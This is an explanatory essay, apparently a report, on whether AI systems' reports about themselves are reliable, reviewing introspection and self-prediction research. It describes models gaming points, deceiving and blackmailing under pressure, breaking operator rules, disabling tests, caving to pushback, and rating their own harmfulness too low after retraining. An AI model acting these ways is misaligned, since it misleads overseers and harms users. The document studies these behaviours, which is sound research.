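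That forecast has partly come true. Eleos assessed Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and a third-party summary, *Eleos AI Research*, describes the model as less suggestible. The model consistently asked for lasting memory and more self-knowledge. It also reported that there were certain tasks it would do if instructed but would not choose. A company would want to know if its own work was among those tasks, though the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted its behaviour.

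The company is in a better position than Eleos because it can check the logs to establish whether an agent ran the tests, whatever the agent says, while nothing comparable can establish whether the agent suffers.

### Building a case for a self-report

When nobody can look up the answer, the engineer has to judge a system's report about itself by other means. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) gives the most detailed plan for doing this. The plan is meant to test whether a system has experiences or desires that would make it matter morally for its own sake, but most of it would work equally well for finding hidden faults.

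The researchers would first train a model on questions about itself that people can already answer, such as whether it could complete a given task, whether it wrote a given passage, and which part of the prompt most influenced its reply. They would leave whole categories of questions out of the training and test the model on those. If a model trained on questions about its abilities also did well on questions about what influenced its replies, that would give some reason to expect accurate answers about things nobody can check.

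Such a model could still be repeating what it had read about AI. To measure this, Perez and Long propose a control model, which gets similar training without the references to itself. For example, the main model learns its own average accuracy on SAT maths questions, while the control learns the average accuracy on those questions in general. Researchers then ask both models about the state that can't be verified and compare how often each claims to have it. If the main model says yes in 30% of replies and the control in 10%, the ratio is 3, and learning about itself has made the main model more likely to say yes.

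That is a clever comparison, but it doesn't show that a yes answer is true. Practice at answering questions about itself may simply have made the model more likely to answer yes. Researchers could test this by asking both models about traits that the main model certainly lacks.

The rest of the plan resembles cross-examination. If a model answers no to "Can you feel pain?" and yes to "Are you able to feel pain?", its answers are unreliable, so Perez and Long would reword the questions and lead the model in opposite directions. They would compare versions of the model that differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of their training examples, and look inside the model for a state that plausibly causes the report. Throughout, they would have developers avoid rewarding or penalising statements about the disputed states, which would help keep the model's denials informative.

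Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the versions learned from much the same text and can all repeat its mistakes.

Consistency can even be a bad sign. *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models* (Pikuliak, 2024) discusses a test of stereotypes in which a model chooses between two words in a sentence, such as whether girls are more "soft" or more "determined" than boys. When researchers swapped the girls and boys, the scores of an older model, RoBERTa, hardly changed (the correlation was 0.95), because the model barely took into account whom the sentence described. An engineer can run a similar check by asking her agent about its own weaknesses and then about those of a very different agent. If the two lists match, she has learned little about either agent.

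*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) offers a way to grade a single recommendation when the right answer is unavailable. Its four tiers of behavioural tests distinguish recommendations that have no support in the situation at hand, those that hold only under some more detailed versions of it, those that hold throughout it, and those that also hold beyond it. An agent's claim that a database change is safe could pass all these tests and still be wrong. But if the agent abandons the claim when the engineer adds an irrelevant detail, she has little reason to trust it, and she can check this in minutes.

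### Does the checking make the report redundant?

A critic may say that if the company has to check the agent's answers against logs and tests, the logs and tests provide all the evidence, and the company has no reason to ask the agent.

This overlooks how much reading an engineer can save by knowing where to look first. Suppose one of 200 changed files contains a serious bug. An engineer who reads them in random order will reach it after about 100 files on average. Now suppose the agent names ten files it is unsure about, and the bug is in one of them half the time. If she reads those ten first, the average falls to about 56. The list saves her nearly half the reading, even though it misses the bug half the time and proves nothing about any file.

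A useless list doesn't lengthen her search on average, since starting with ten random files is no worse than starting anywhere else. Even a list designed to steer her away from the bug adds only five files to her search on average, as long as she keeps reading. The danger is that she stops after the tenth file and misses the bug.

Explanations can guide a search in the same way. The PocketOS agent's mention of a credential mismatch proved nothing, but an investigator could use it to decide what to change first in a rerun.

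Matching evidence also supports a specific report more than a vague one. If the agent says it disabled the currency test at 2:14 p.m. and the log confirms it, the agent is very unlikely to have guessed, though it may have read the log. "I may have made some mistakes" would fit almost any log. The engineer doesn't need to check every statement, because if a random sample is accurate, she has evidence about the rest.

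### Can anyone check a speaker and still trust her?

Someone who phones the restaurant to confirm that her husband was at dinner doesn't trust him. If checking rules out trust, the corroboration view may explain how to do without trust rather than how to justify it.

Part of the worry concerns what people owe one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a major question whether testimony justifies belief as evidence or through something else, such as the speaker's assurance. If a speaker gives her word, a hearer who checks it has in a sense refused it. An AI system that takes no responsibility for its statements cannot give that kind of assurance, so an engineer who checks its answers against the log does not slight anyone. The philosopher Jörg Löschke makes a similar distinction in the talk *Credible LLMs*, arguing that people should assess language models for credibility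 rather than trustworthiness.

The other part, about monitoring, also applies to machines. If trust begins only when monitoring stops, as Ferrario and colleagues hold, a company that checks every statement its agent makes doesn't trust the agent. Checking every statement may still be right for the payment system.

But staying alert for problems is different from checking what a speaker says. Some non-reductionists say a hearer may believe people by default only if she would notice signs of a problem, and they still regard her as taking the speaker's word. An engineer who has stopped comparing the system's statements with logs, but would investigate if customers complained, is in much the same position.

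Checking can also come before trust. Suppose the company compares everything the agent says about its test runs with the logs for six months, finds it accurate, and then checks only a random one in twenty statements. It now trusts the other nineteen without checking them. It has also verified that the agent has accurate information about itself on this one subject, as the self-knowledge view requires.

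So the two views are closer than they first appear, but the corroboration view lets the company use the agent's statements as leads from the first day and extend trust one subject at a time. An agent that reports its test runs perfectly may still be unable to explain accurately why it prefers one fix to another, and the company can keep checking those explanations.

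## Can models report their own internal states?

Engineers can check a log to see whether the coding agent ran the tests, but not whether it mistook the live database for the test copy, because that mistake happened inside the model. If the agent says after an accident that it made this mistake, it may be reporting an internal state or giving the excuse an engineer would give. On both the self-knowledge view and the corroboration view, such reports are of little use unless a model's internal states influence what it says about them. Researchers have tested for this influence but disagree about what the results mean, partly because they define introspection differently.

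### Four definitions and one example

A language model's temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At each step the model gives every possible next word a probability *p*, and separate software picks one. A temperature of *T* changes each *p* to *p*^(1/*T*), rescaled so that the total is still 1. Suppose a model writing about an elephant gives "grey" a probability of 90% and "purple" 10%. At *T* = 2 the probabilities become 75% and 25%, and at *T* = 0.5 they become about 99% and 1%. Higher temperatures therefore produce stranger text. An experimenter can ask a model whether its temperature is high or low and check the answer against the actual setting.

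In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini about its sampling temperature. At first it usually denied having one. Once they told it that it did, it described its recent replies as consistent and unadventurous and correctly answered "low". They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because they define an introspective self-report as one that accurately describes an internal state and is causally linked to it. Here the temperature influenced the answer through the text of the earlier replies. They reject Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants, which included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini couldn't have done that, and was probably imitating what human poets say.

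Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. His fever causes him to report a fever, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. A process counts as introspection only if it reveals a system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

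Gemini's answer fails that test because another model could have judged the same text. Song and colleagues tested whether models have any advantage in judging their own temperature. They had four models from OpenAI and Google write factual, neutral or crazy sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and neither judgement was better than chance. Comșa and Shanahan also require self-reports to be accurate, and these models' temperature reports weren't reliably accurate.

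Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

- **Accuracy.** The report is true.
- **Grounding.** The report would have been different if the state had been different. A model that calls itself a language model only because its developers trained it to say so is accurate but ungrounded.
- **Internality.** The state influences the report by a route inside the model. Working out the state by reading one's own earlier output doesn't count, so Gemini's answer fails here too.
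- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state before it puts this into words. If a researcher stimulated a model's activations for "love" and asked what it was thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and then simply be pushed into saying "love". That would be true, but the model would have recognised nothing beforehand.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require both privileged access and a strict version of Lindsey's last condition, which they call second-order computation. The report must come from a representation that is *about* another of the model's representations. It isn't enough for one internal state to respond to another, since this happens at every layer of every language model. For example, a model uses its activations to decide that a film review is positive, but we wouldn't call that introspection. Judging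 the sampling temperature from a strange sentence likewise requires only representations of the sentence.

A model could in principle do better at the temperature task. It computes how probable each possible next word is, and the word the software chooses then appears in the text. If the software kept choosing words the model had rated improbable, the model would have evidence of a high temperature that someone reading only the text would lack.

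### How concept injection works

Temperature affects the text a model generates, so a model may report its temperature correctly by reading that text. Lindsey's experiments avoid this problem by changing the model's activations while keeping the text the same. The experiments have five steps.

1. The researcher asks the model to talk about bread and records its activations at one layer just before it answers. Subtracting the average for many other words leaves a pattern specific to bread.
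2. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model's processing, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, he adds the bread pattern to its activations: new activation = old activation + *α* × bread pattern. The number *α* sets the strength. If it is too low the model notices nothing, and if it is too high the model writes gibberish.
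4. In control trials he asks the same question and injects nothing.
5. Another model grades the answers. A success requires the model to say that it detects a thought *before* it mentions bread, and then to name bread correctly.

The order matters because injecting a concept tends to make a model mention it. A model that had already produced the word "bread" could infer the injection from that odd output.

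Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Anthropic's released models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. Lindsey also injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no, and the models did not say yes more often. But when he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without telling it what to look for, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. This is discouraging for a company that hopes its agent will warn it without being asked. These models are now several generations old, and Lindsey expected the ability to grow as models improved.

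In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he had injected the activation pattern for "bread" earlier, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations. If an agent deletes a file and says it meant to, that statement might carry real information even if the reason it gives is invented.

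### Noticing without knowing what

Lindsey's 20% counts only trials in which the model both noticed an injection and named the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models and measured the two abilities separately. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained a much smaller model for the task. The table gives the best results. For one of the untrained open models, the best results for noticing and naming come from different layers.

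| Model | Noticed the injection | Also named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-7B after training (Fonseca Rivera) | 95% | 85% | 0 of 60 |

About three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names were "apple", whereas partial recognition of the concept should have produced near misses, such as "flour" for "bread". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21%. Excluding "apple", the wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect *that* something is unusual and then guess *what*. They think correct names come mostly from the injected pattern directly making its own word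 more likely in the answer. Consistent with this, Qwen mentioned the concept far less often when they stopped injecting before it began to reply. They compare the models to people in Nisbett and Wilson's account, who may notice something real and then make up its content.

Some of the yeses did not come from detecting an injection. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and it answered yes in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers where Qwen did best on these checks, it still answered yes more often about its own injected thoughts than to any of the check questions, so part of the effect is real, but not all of the 53.9% should count as detection.

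Fonseca Rivera showed that training can remove much of the poor performance. Before training, DeepSeek-7B succeeded once in 240 trials. He trained a small adapter on 40 concepts and tested the model on 20 others, injecting each concept's activation pattern at a single point in the text. The model detected 95% of the injections at every strength. It correctly named 85% of the test concepts at the weakest strength but 55% at the strongest, where it often got stuck repeating itself. With only 20 test concepts, the 85% has a confidence interval of 64% to 95%. The training may have taught the model to translate activation patterns into words, and Fonseca Rivera doesn't claim that the model has metacognitive representations.

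### From injection to answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, comes to answer yes when asked whether something has been injected. They describe components called gates, which push the model towards answering no and are most active when nothing has been injected. Hundreds of thousands of other components each respond weakly to some kind of unusual activation and suppress the gates. When enough of them respond, the model stops answering no. Switching off these other components during an injection roughly doubled the activity of the main gate.

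The researchers also tested whether injections simply push the model along a line from no to yes. If so, reversing an injection that produced a yes should produce a no. For pairs of easily detected concepts, they injected the difference between the two, then its opposite. The model reported an injection both times in 23% of pairs, so a push towards yes may contribute to the model's reports but can't fully explain them.

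Gemma learned to tell whether a thought was present only in the later stages of its training. The version that had only learned to predict text claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model family whose developers publish every stage, the ability first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Later training also seems to hide some of the ability, perhaps by teaching assistants to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation direction that underlies refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. When they instead added one trained vector to the model, detection rose by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms.

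*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar hidden signal in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Its written answers denied the injections, but its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detecting them. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

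Better questions don't always get models to report their internal states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting pain states that changed how models behaved. The states could still be read from the activations at the point where the answer formed, and models could learn to name them without error. Yet when asked, models rarely reported the states more often than matched controls did, and never by more than 2.2 percentage points.

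### Could the input explain the reports?

Singh and colleagues argue that some apparent introspection is just ordinary reading of the text. They re-examined an experiment in which Li Ji-An and colleagues used a Llama model's activations to sort sentences about everyday conduct into two groups. Given some labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences fairly well, which could suggest that it was consulting those activations. But the groups also reflected what the sentences meant, such as whether somebody had done wrong. When Singh and colleagues created labels unrelated to meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always picking the larger group. In another version of the test, a simple classifier matched or beat the model using only the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them.

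They found the same weakness in a test of whether models can report a conflict between what they know and what a prompt tells them. A prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to rate the strength of one of its competing "beliefs" on a three-level scale. Models were right 42% to 54% of the time, while classifiers given only the two names (here, France and Rome) were right 50% to 57% of the time.

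This criticism doesn't apply to concept injection, because the text is identical with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues accept that it satisfies privileged access, but they object that "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which of these the model detected. They therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unaltered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often called these trials injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart.

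This confusion may matter less for security than it seems. Few attackers can edit a commercial model's activations, but anyone can hide an instruction in a web page that the agent will read. An alarm that responds to both kinds of interference would be useful, as long as engineers didn't treat it as evidence of the source.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations *is* introspection if the report depends on the anomaly through an internal route and doesn't simply translate it into words. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked three small models where the anomaly was. The models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for guessing. They scored below chance when the injected patterns were random but of the same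 size, so they weren't just responding to the size of the anomaly.

Zou and colleagues then altered the components that carry information between positions in the text. Resetting one group to its normal values made the models answer "none" more often, although the injection was still there. Redirecting another group towards a different position made that position the most common answer. This is good evidence of grounding, because the researchers changed the report by changing the internal process that produced it.

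However, locating a disturbance may be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed OLMo 3 32B's internal processing of one of nine sentences, then trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of the main training, the model had reached 90%. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A disturbance evidently leaves traces that are easy to detect. Locating it doesn't require a general ability to inspect oneself, and a model's success at this task gives little reason to expect that it could explain why it chose one database change over another.

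Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer the best evidence that models detect more than a generic disturbance. They measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the concept the model picked, which is how much the pick reduces uncertainty about the injection. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect picks would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and unrelated picks would give 0. The model reached 0.61 bits, and 1.05 with the helpful document. Lederman and Mahowald answer that injecting a concept makes it more likely to appear in the answer whether or not the model recognises it, and that this experiment doesn't clearly separate that effect from recognition.

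The experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In several models, some reports depend on internal changes that the text doesn't reveal. Without special training, those reports usually indicate that something is odd but identify it poorly. Whether this counts as introspection depends mostly on the definition.

### Is there anyone to introspect?

The philosopher Daria Zakharova thinks that even a perfect score on such tests would not establish introspection. Her paper *Missing the Subject* argues that introspection gives a subject knowledge of *its own* states, and that a language model has no lasting subject to own them. Each turn of a conversation is a separate run of the program, perhaps in a different data centre. The program connects the turns by rereading a written record. A fictional character doesn't introspect just because a novelist writes it a diary full of inner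 life.

Zakharova has another argument for readers who would accept a subject that exists only for a moment. A woman who feels hungry can be wrong about whether it is hunger, but she can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger she feels is somebody else's. A model that judges temperature from a piece of text could be judging another system's temperature, since any system could have written the text. Zakharova adds that if monitoring one's own states were enough for introspection, many machines that plainly don't introspect would qualify.

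Concept injection partly answers the argument about ownership, because the information comes from the model's own activations, not from the text. But Qwen was also willing to say that another model had received the thought, apparently because its internal signal of the injection didn't identify Qwen as the model affected. This is the kind of mistake Zakharova has in mind.

This matters in practice when several agents share one transcript. An engineer who asks an agent whether it was unsure about a change needs to know that the answer describes that agent and not another agent whose notes it has just read. She can test whether the agent confuses the two without deciding whether it has a self. Drivers similarly rely on a fuel gauge because it is connected to the right tank, although the gauge has no self.

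### What a company needs from a report

Someone who relies on a report mainly needs accuracy and grounding. If an agent says it mistook the live database for the test copy, the engineer wants this to be true, and she wants the agent to have said something else if it had known the database was live. A report based on the agent's own notes could meet both conditions, as Comșa and Shanahan allow, and still be useful. Internality matters when the notes might be incomplete or misleading, since the report would then inherit their faults.

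Privileged access determines whether the company should ask the agent or someone else. If a second model can read the transcript and judge the first one's state equally well, the company gains nothing special by asking the first. But the comparison depends on what the outsider can see. Rubin and colleagues' classifier located disturbances better than the finished model did, at 99% against 90%, but it needed the model's activations and several hundred labelled examples. Without those, a somewhat worse report from the agent may be the best the company can get.

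Second-order computation matters more for questions about minds, such as whether a model has a point of view or whether its reports could be evidence of experience. It might also have a practical benefit, because a system that truly represented its own processing ought to detect more kinds of alteration than a simple rule would. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. Such a rule could be very reliable until someone altered the activations without crossing the threshold. But the company can test directly whether a system detects a wide range of alterations, by trying kinds that the developers never used, without first settling what makes one state *about* another.

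Even on the easiest definition, current results fall well short of what a company would need. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) expresses the hope that a model might one day monitor itself and flag deceptive reasoning before it does harm. Suppose an agent noticed 20% of tampering, as Opus 4.1 noticed and named 20% of injections, and someone tampered with one session in 1,000. Engineers would learn very little from the agent's silence.

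The agent's alarms could be just as unhelpful. By the 3/*n* rule, an agent that raises no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3%. At that rate, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms and 20 true ones in 100,000 sessions, and engineers would soon ignore them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.02%. Showing that would take about 15,000 control trials without a false alarm, though each trial takes few resources.

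### An experiment that would decide more

Nearly all these experiments use states that researchers put into the model, but the company wants to know about states that arise in ordinary work. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, suggests starting with natural states that can be checked exactly. Many models send each word through a few of their many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and the computer running the model can record which ones. A model could be asked, for example, which expert ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat". If the layer has 256 experts, a random guess would be right once in 256 tries. Geiping calls the ability to answer such questions proprioception, after the human sense of where one's limbs are, and found that models can learn it. He distinguishes it from introspection because outsiders can measure the states involved.

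The same principle could be used to test the coding agent on a state that matters. Investigators would look for the activation pattern that distinguishes work on the live database from work on the test copy, and confirm that the pattern makes the agent more careful. They would then transplant the pattern between sessions, so that the text indicated one database and the internal state indicated the other, and ask the agent which one it had thought it was using. If its answers followed the internal state, they would be grounded in that state, whereas answers that followed the text would be inferences any reader could make.

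Three additions would address the main objections. Injecting unrelated patterns of the same size would show whether the agent was responding only to being disturbed. Asking a second model to judge from the same transcript would test whether the agent has privileged access to its own state. The investigators would also need to rule out what Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces the right words without going through the state those words describe. To do this, they could cancel the pattern in the components that control the agent's caution and see whether the report changed too.

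Singh and colleagues would not be satisfied if the agent answered "live" only because its activations now favoured that word. Investigators could ask whether its view of the database had *changed* during the session, which it couldn't answer by reading off its current state. They could also see whether it used the answer, for instance by checking the connection before deleting anything. Consistent success with many kinds of state would be strong evidence for second-order computation, though Zakharova would still ask whose states they were.

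If the agent's answers always followed the text, its account of what it had been thinking would deserve no more weight than a bystander's. If they followed its internal state instead, the company would have grounds to rely on what the agent said about that state, but would have to repeat the test for any other state.

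## Do models' descriptions of themselves predict what they do?

Before the company lets its agent work unreviewed, it wants to know what the agent will do over the next thousand jobs, such as whether the agent will disable a failing test when a job is taking a long time. An engineer could ask the agent, and testers could check its answer against what it does without settling what introspection is.

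### Predicting the next reply

Early results were encouraging. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of replies they had not yet given. A typical question was what the second character of the model's reply would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". The researchers then gave the model that phrase in a separate conversation. If it wrote "Fuji", the right prediction was "u". They asked for a feature because a model asked to predict the whole reply could ignore the "if" and just complete the phrase. The model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning.

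At first the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 49%.

A model could have learned this much from the examples alone, without any access to itself. So the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time, and reached only about 35% with more examples. Similarly, GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, while Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude's answers, its predictions matched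 its new behaviour more often than its old (35% against 22%), although they had not retrained it to predict itself.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate the reply internally and then read off the feature. This would explain why the models failed on longer replies, where they could not predict whether a film review they wrote would be favourable or what they would call the main character of a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", which is the question closest to the company's. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. The researchers admit that anyone who wants to know a model's one-word reply can just run the model.

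Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a similar advantage without any fine-tuning. Models had to predict a particular word of their next reply, work out which of several paraphrased questions had produced a given answer, and guess a secret word from clues they had written themselves. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

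In another of their tests, a model had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions came closer to its considered choices than its immediate answers did. But Naphade and colleagues looked inside a smaller model and found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the dilemma. They think this leads to a more careful analysis. If so, some of the improvement comes from that analysis and not from self-knowledge.

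### Describing a habit that nobody mentioned

The company might learn more from the 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues that a model trained on insecure code could say that it wrote insecure code, although no training example described the habit. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated that experiment and two others from the same study. They trained one model to choose risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to steer a person into saying a secret word without saying it first. Then they asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the training 100% of the time for gambles, 82% for code and about 70% for the word game.

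The researchers got almost as good results with the smallest possible adapter, which can push a model's activations in only one direction, and with a single fixed pattern added to the activations without any adapter. The ability therefore looks modest, because a constant push towards "risk" could make a model choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked about its preferences, without the model keeping track of its own choices. The patterns for gambles and code had almost nothing in common, and using one to get reports about the other worked only 10% to 22% of the time. A model that correctly reports that it writes insecure code may therefore be unable to report its other habits.

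Such reports could still be a useful warning. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model harmful in ways unrelated to either subject. They then tried to reverse the damage by fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts and had the models rate themselves, sometimes indirectly. For instance, a model might be told to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmful and in another if it was harmless.

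Across 15 versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean identical rankings). But the repaired models underrated their own harmfulness. On a 0-to-1 scale, the trivia models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 after the repair, while their self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The full-size model did improve, to 0.18, which implies that the two smaller ones still averaged about 0.56. A company that retrained a faulty agent and then asked it whether the fault was gone could easily get the wrong answer.

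It is also unclear whether the damaged models were describing themselves or had just become more likely to say bad things about AI. Researchers could find out by asking the models how harmful AI assistants are in general.

### Is the description about this model?

*Strangers to Themselves* makes that comparison on a large scale. It covers twelve model entries: six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Nine evaluations measure what the models do:

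- how often they answer knowledge questions correctly
- whether they abandon correct answers under pushback
- whether they pick an answer they believe is wrong because it earns more points
- whether they treat applicants differently by age, sex or race
- whether they use forbidden tools under pressure
- whether they lie under pressure
- whether they resort to blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die
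- whether, as an airline's agent, they break its rules
- whether, in the same job, they hand the customer over to a person

The pushback evaluation, for example, measures sycophancy. A model answers about 20 questions in each of many academic subjects, and after each answer a user insists that a different one is right. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it gives up. The researchers test how well various methods predict which subjects have high rates. They measure this with the correlation *r* between predicted and measured rates, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means no such relationship.

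When Llama 3.3 70B was asked how often it would give way in 100 such situations, its answer was 0 for every subject. Identical answers can't distinguish risky subjects from safe ones, so its predictions scored zero. When Llama was given the exact questions, its score rose to 0.20. Predicting Llama's behavior from the average of the other models' measured rates scored 0.37, without using any of Llama's self-reports.

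These scores mean little without a noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could expect. If a model gives way 20% of the time on some subject, a test of 20 questions could easily measure 10% or 30%, so even a perfect forecast would look wrong. The researchers simulated pairs of repeat measurements and checked how closely they agreed. The ceiling is the square root of that agreement:

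ceiling = √reliability

With a reliability of 0.64, the highest achievable correlation is 0.8, so a correlation of 0.24 is 30% of the maximum. The researchers dropped cases with a reliability below 0.5, because a poor score in those cases might have meant only that there was nothing measurable to predict.

Because models behave so much alike, the researchers also estimated how much there is to know about one model in particular:

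model-specific share = 1 − (*r*ₒ / ceiling)²

where *r*ₒ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates. If *r*ₒ is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8, the share is 44%. It was only about 4% for the knowledge questions, since models tend to find the same subjects hard. It reached about 97% for breaking the airline's rules, so there was plenty for a model to know about itself there, although the final test had only seven cases per model.

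The researchers tried fifteen methods of prediction in all. The table gives average correlations for the most informative comparisons.

| What the predictor had | Model asked about itself | Control | Control's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | Same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record on other cases | +0.19 | A different model reading the same record | +0.28 |
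| The exact test items | +0.24 | Same question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | Average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | (not asked) | Average of that behaviour | +0.53 |

Each control rules out a different way of mistaking general knowledge for self-knowledge. The questions about AI agents in general test whether the word "you" makes a difference. It does not seem to, since the gap of 0.04 in the third row is small enough to be noise. The second row tests whether a model has an advantage in interpreting its own record, and the fourth tests whether its answers are more informative about it than other models' answers. The researchers also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The fit was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

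Improving the questions did not help much. In one variant, models reported only *how many* behaviours on a list they would engage in, so they didn't have to admit to any particular one. The correlation between these reports and the models' actual behaviour was zero. The models answered consistently when the researchers repeated their questions, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain the failure.

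When models saw the exact items, their predictions still added a little information beyond the average of other models' behaviour, with a partial correlation of 0.12. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or the models may simply have read the items well. The three leading models' self-reports were no better than the smaller models', but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement. Some of the leading models never misbehaved in certain evaluations, perhaps because they recognised a test, so there was no misbehaviour to predict. In the evaluations with long tasks, models saw only the opening situation and may have predicted poorly because the rest was hard to foresee.

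### What changes when the question says "you"

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers were more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, models estimated their own rates as 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher than AI agents in general when they had only a description. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it carries a little less weight than the comparisons they had planned.

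A model's answer about itself can be both more flattering and more accurate than its answer about AI agents in general. When asked about picking wrong answers to earn points, models gave rates 32 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Their estimates for themselves were only 2 points too low, while their general estimates were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, though, models put their own rates 19 points too low on average, compared with 7 points for the general question.

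Questions about a model's own behavior and questions about AI agents in general seem to prompt different kinds of answers. Models tend to answer "would you" with a rule, and in one comparison 72% of these answers were zero. The same models more often estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents in general, and 49% of those answers were zero. Models can also deny misconduct more strongly when the question describes it explicitly. One small Gemini model estimated that it chose higher-scoring answers 75% of the time, but lowered the estimate to zero when the description made clear that this meant choosing wrong answers for points.

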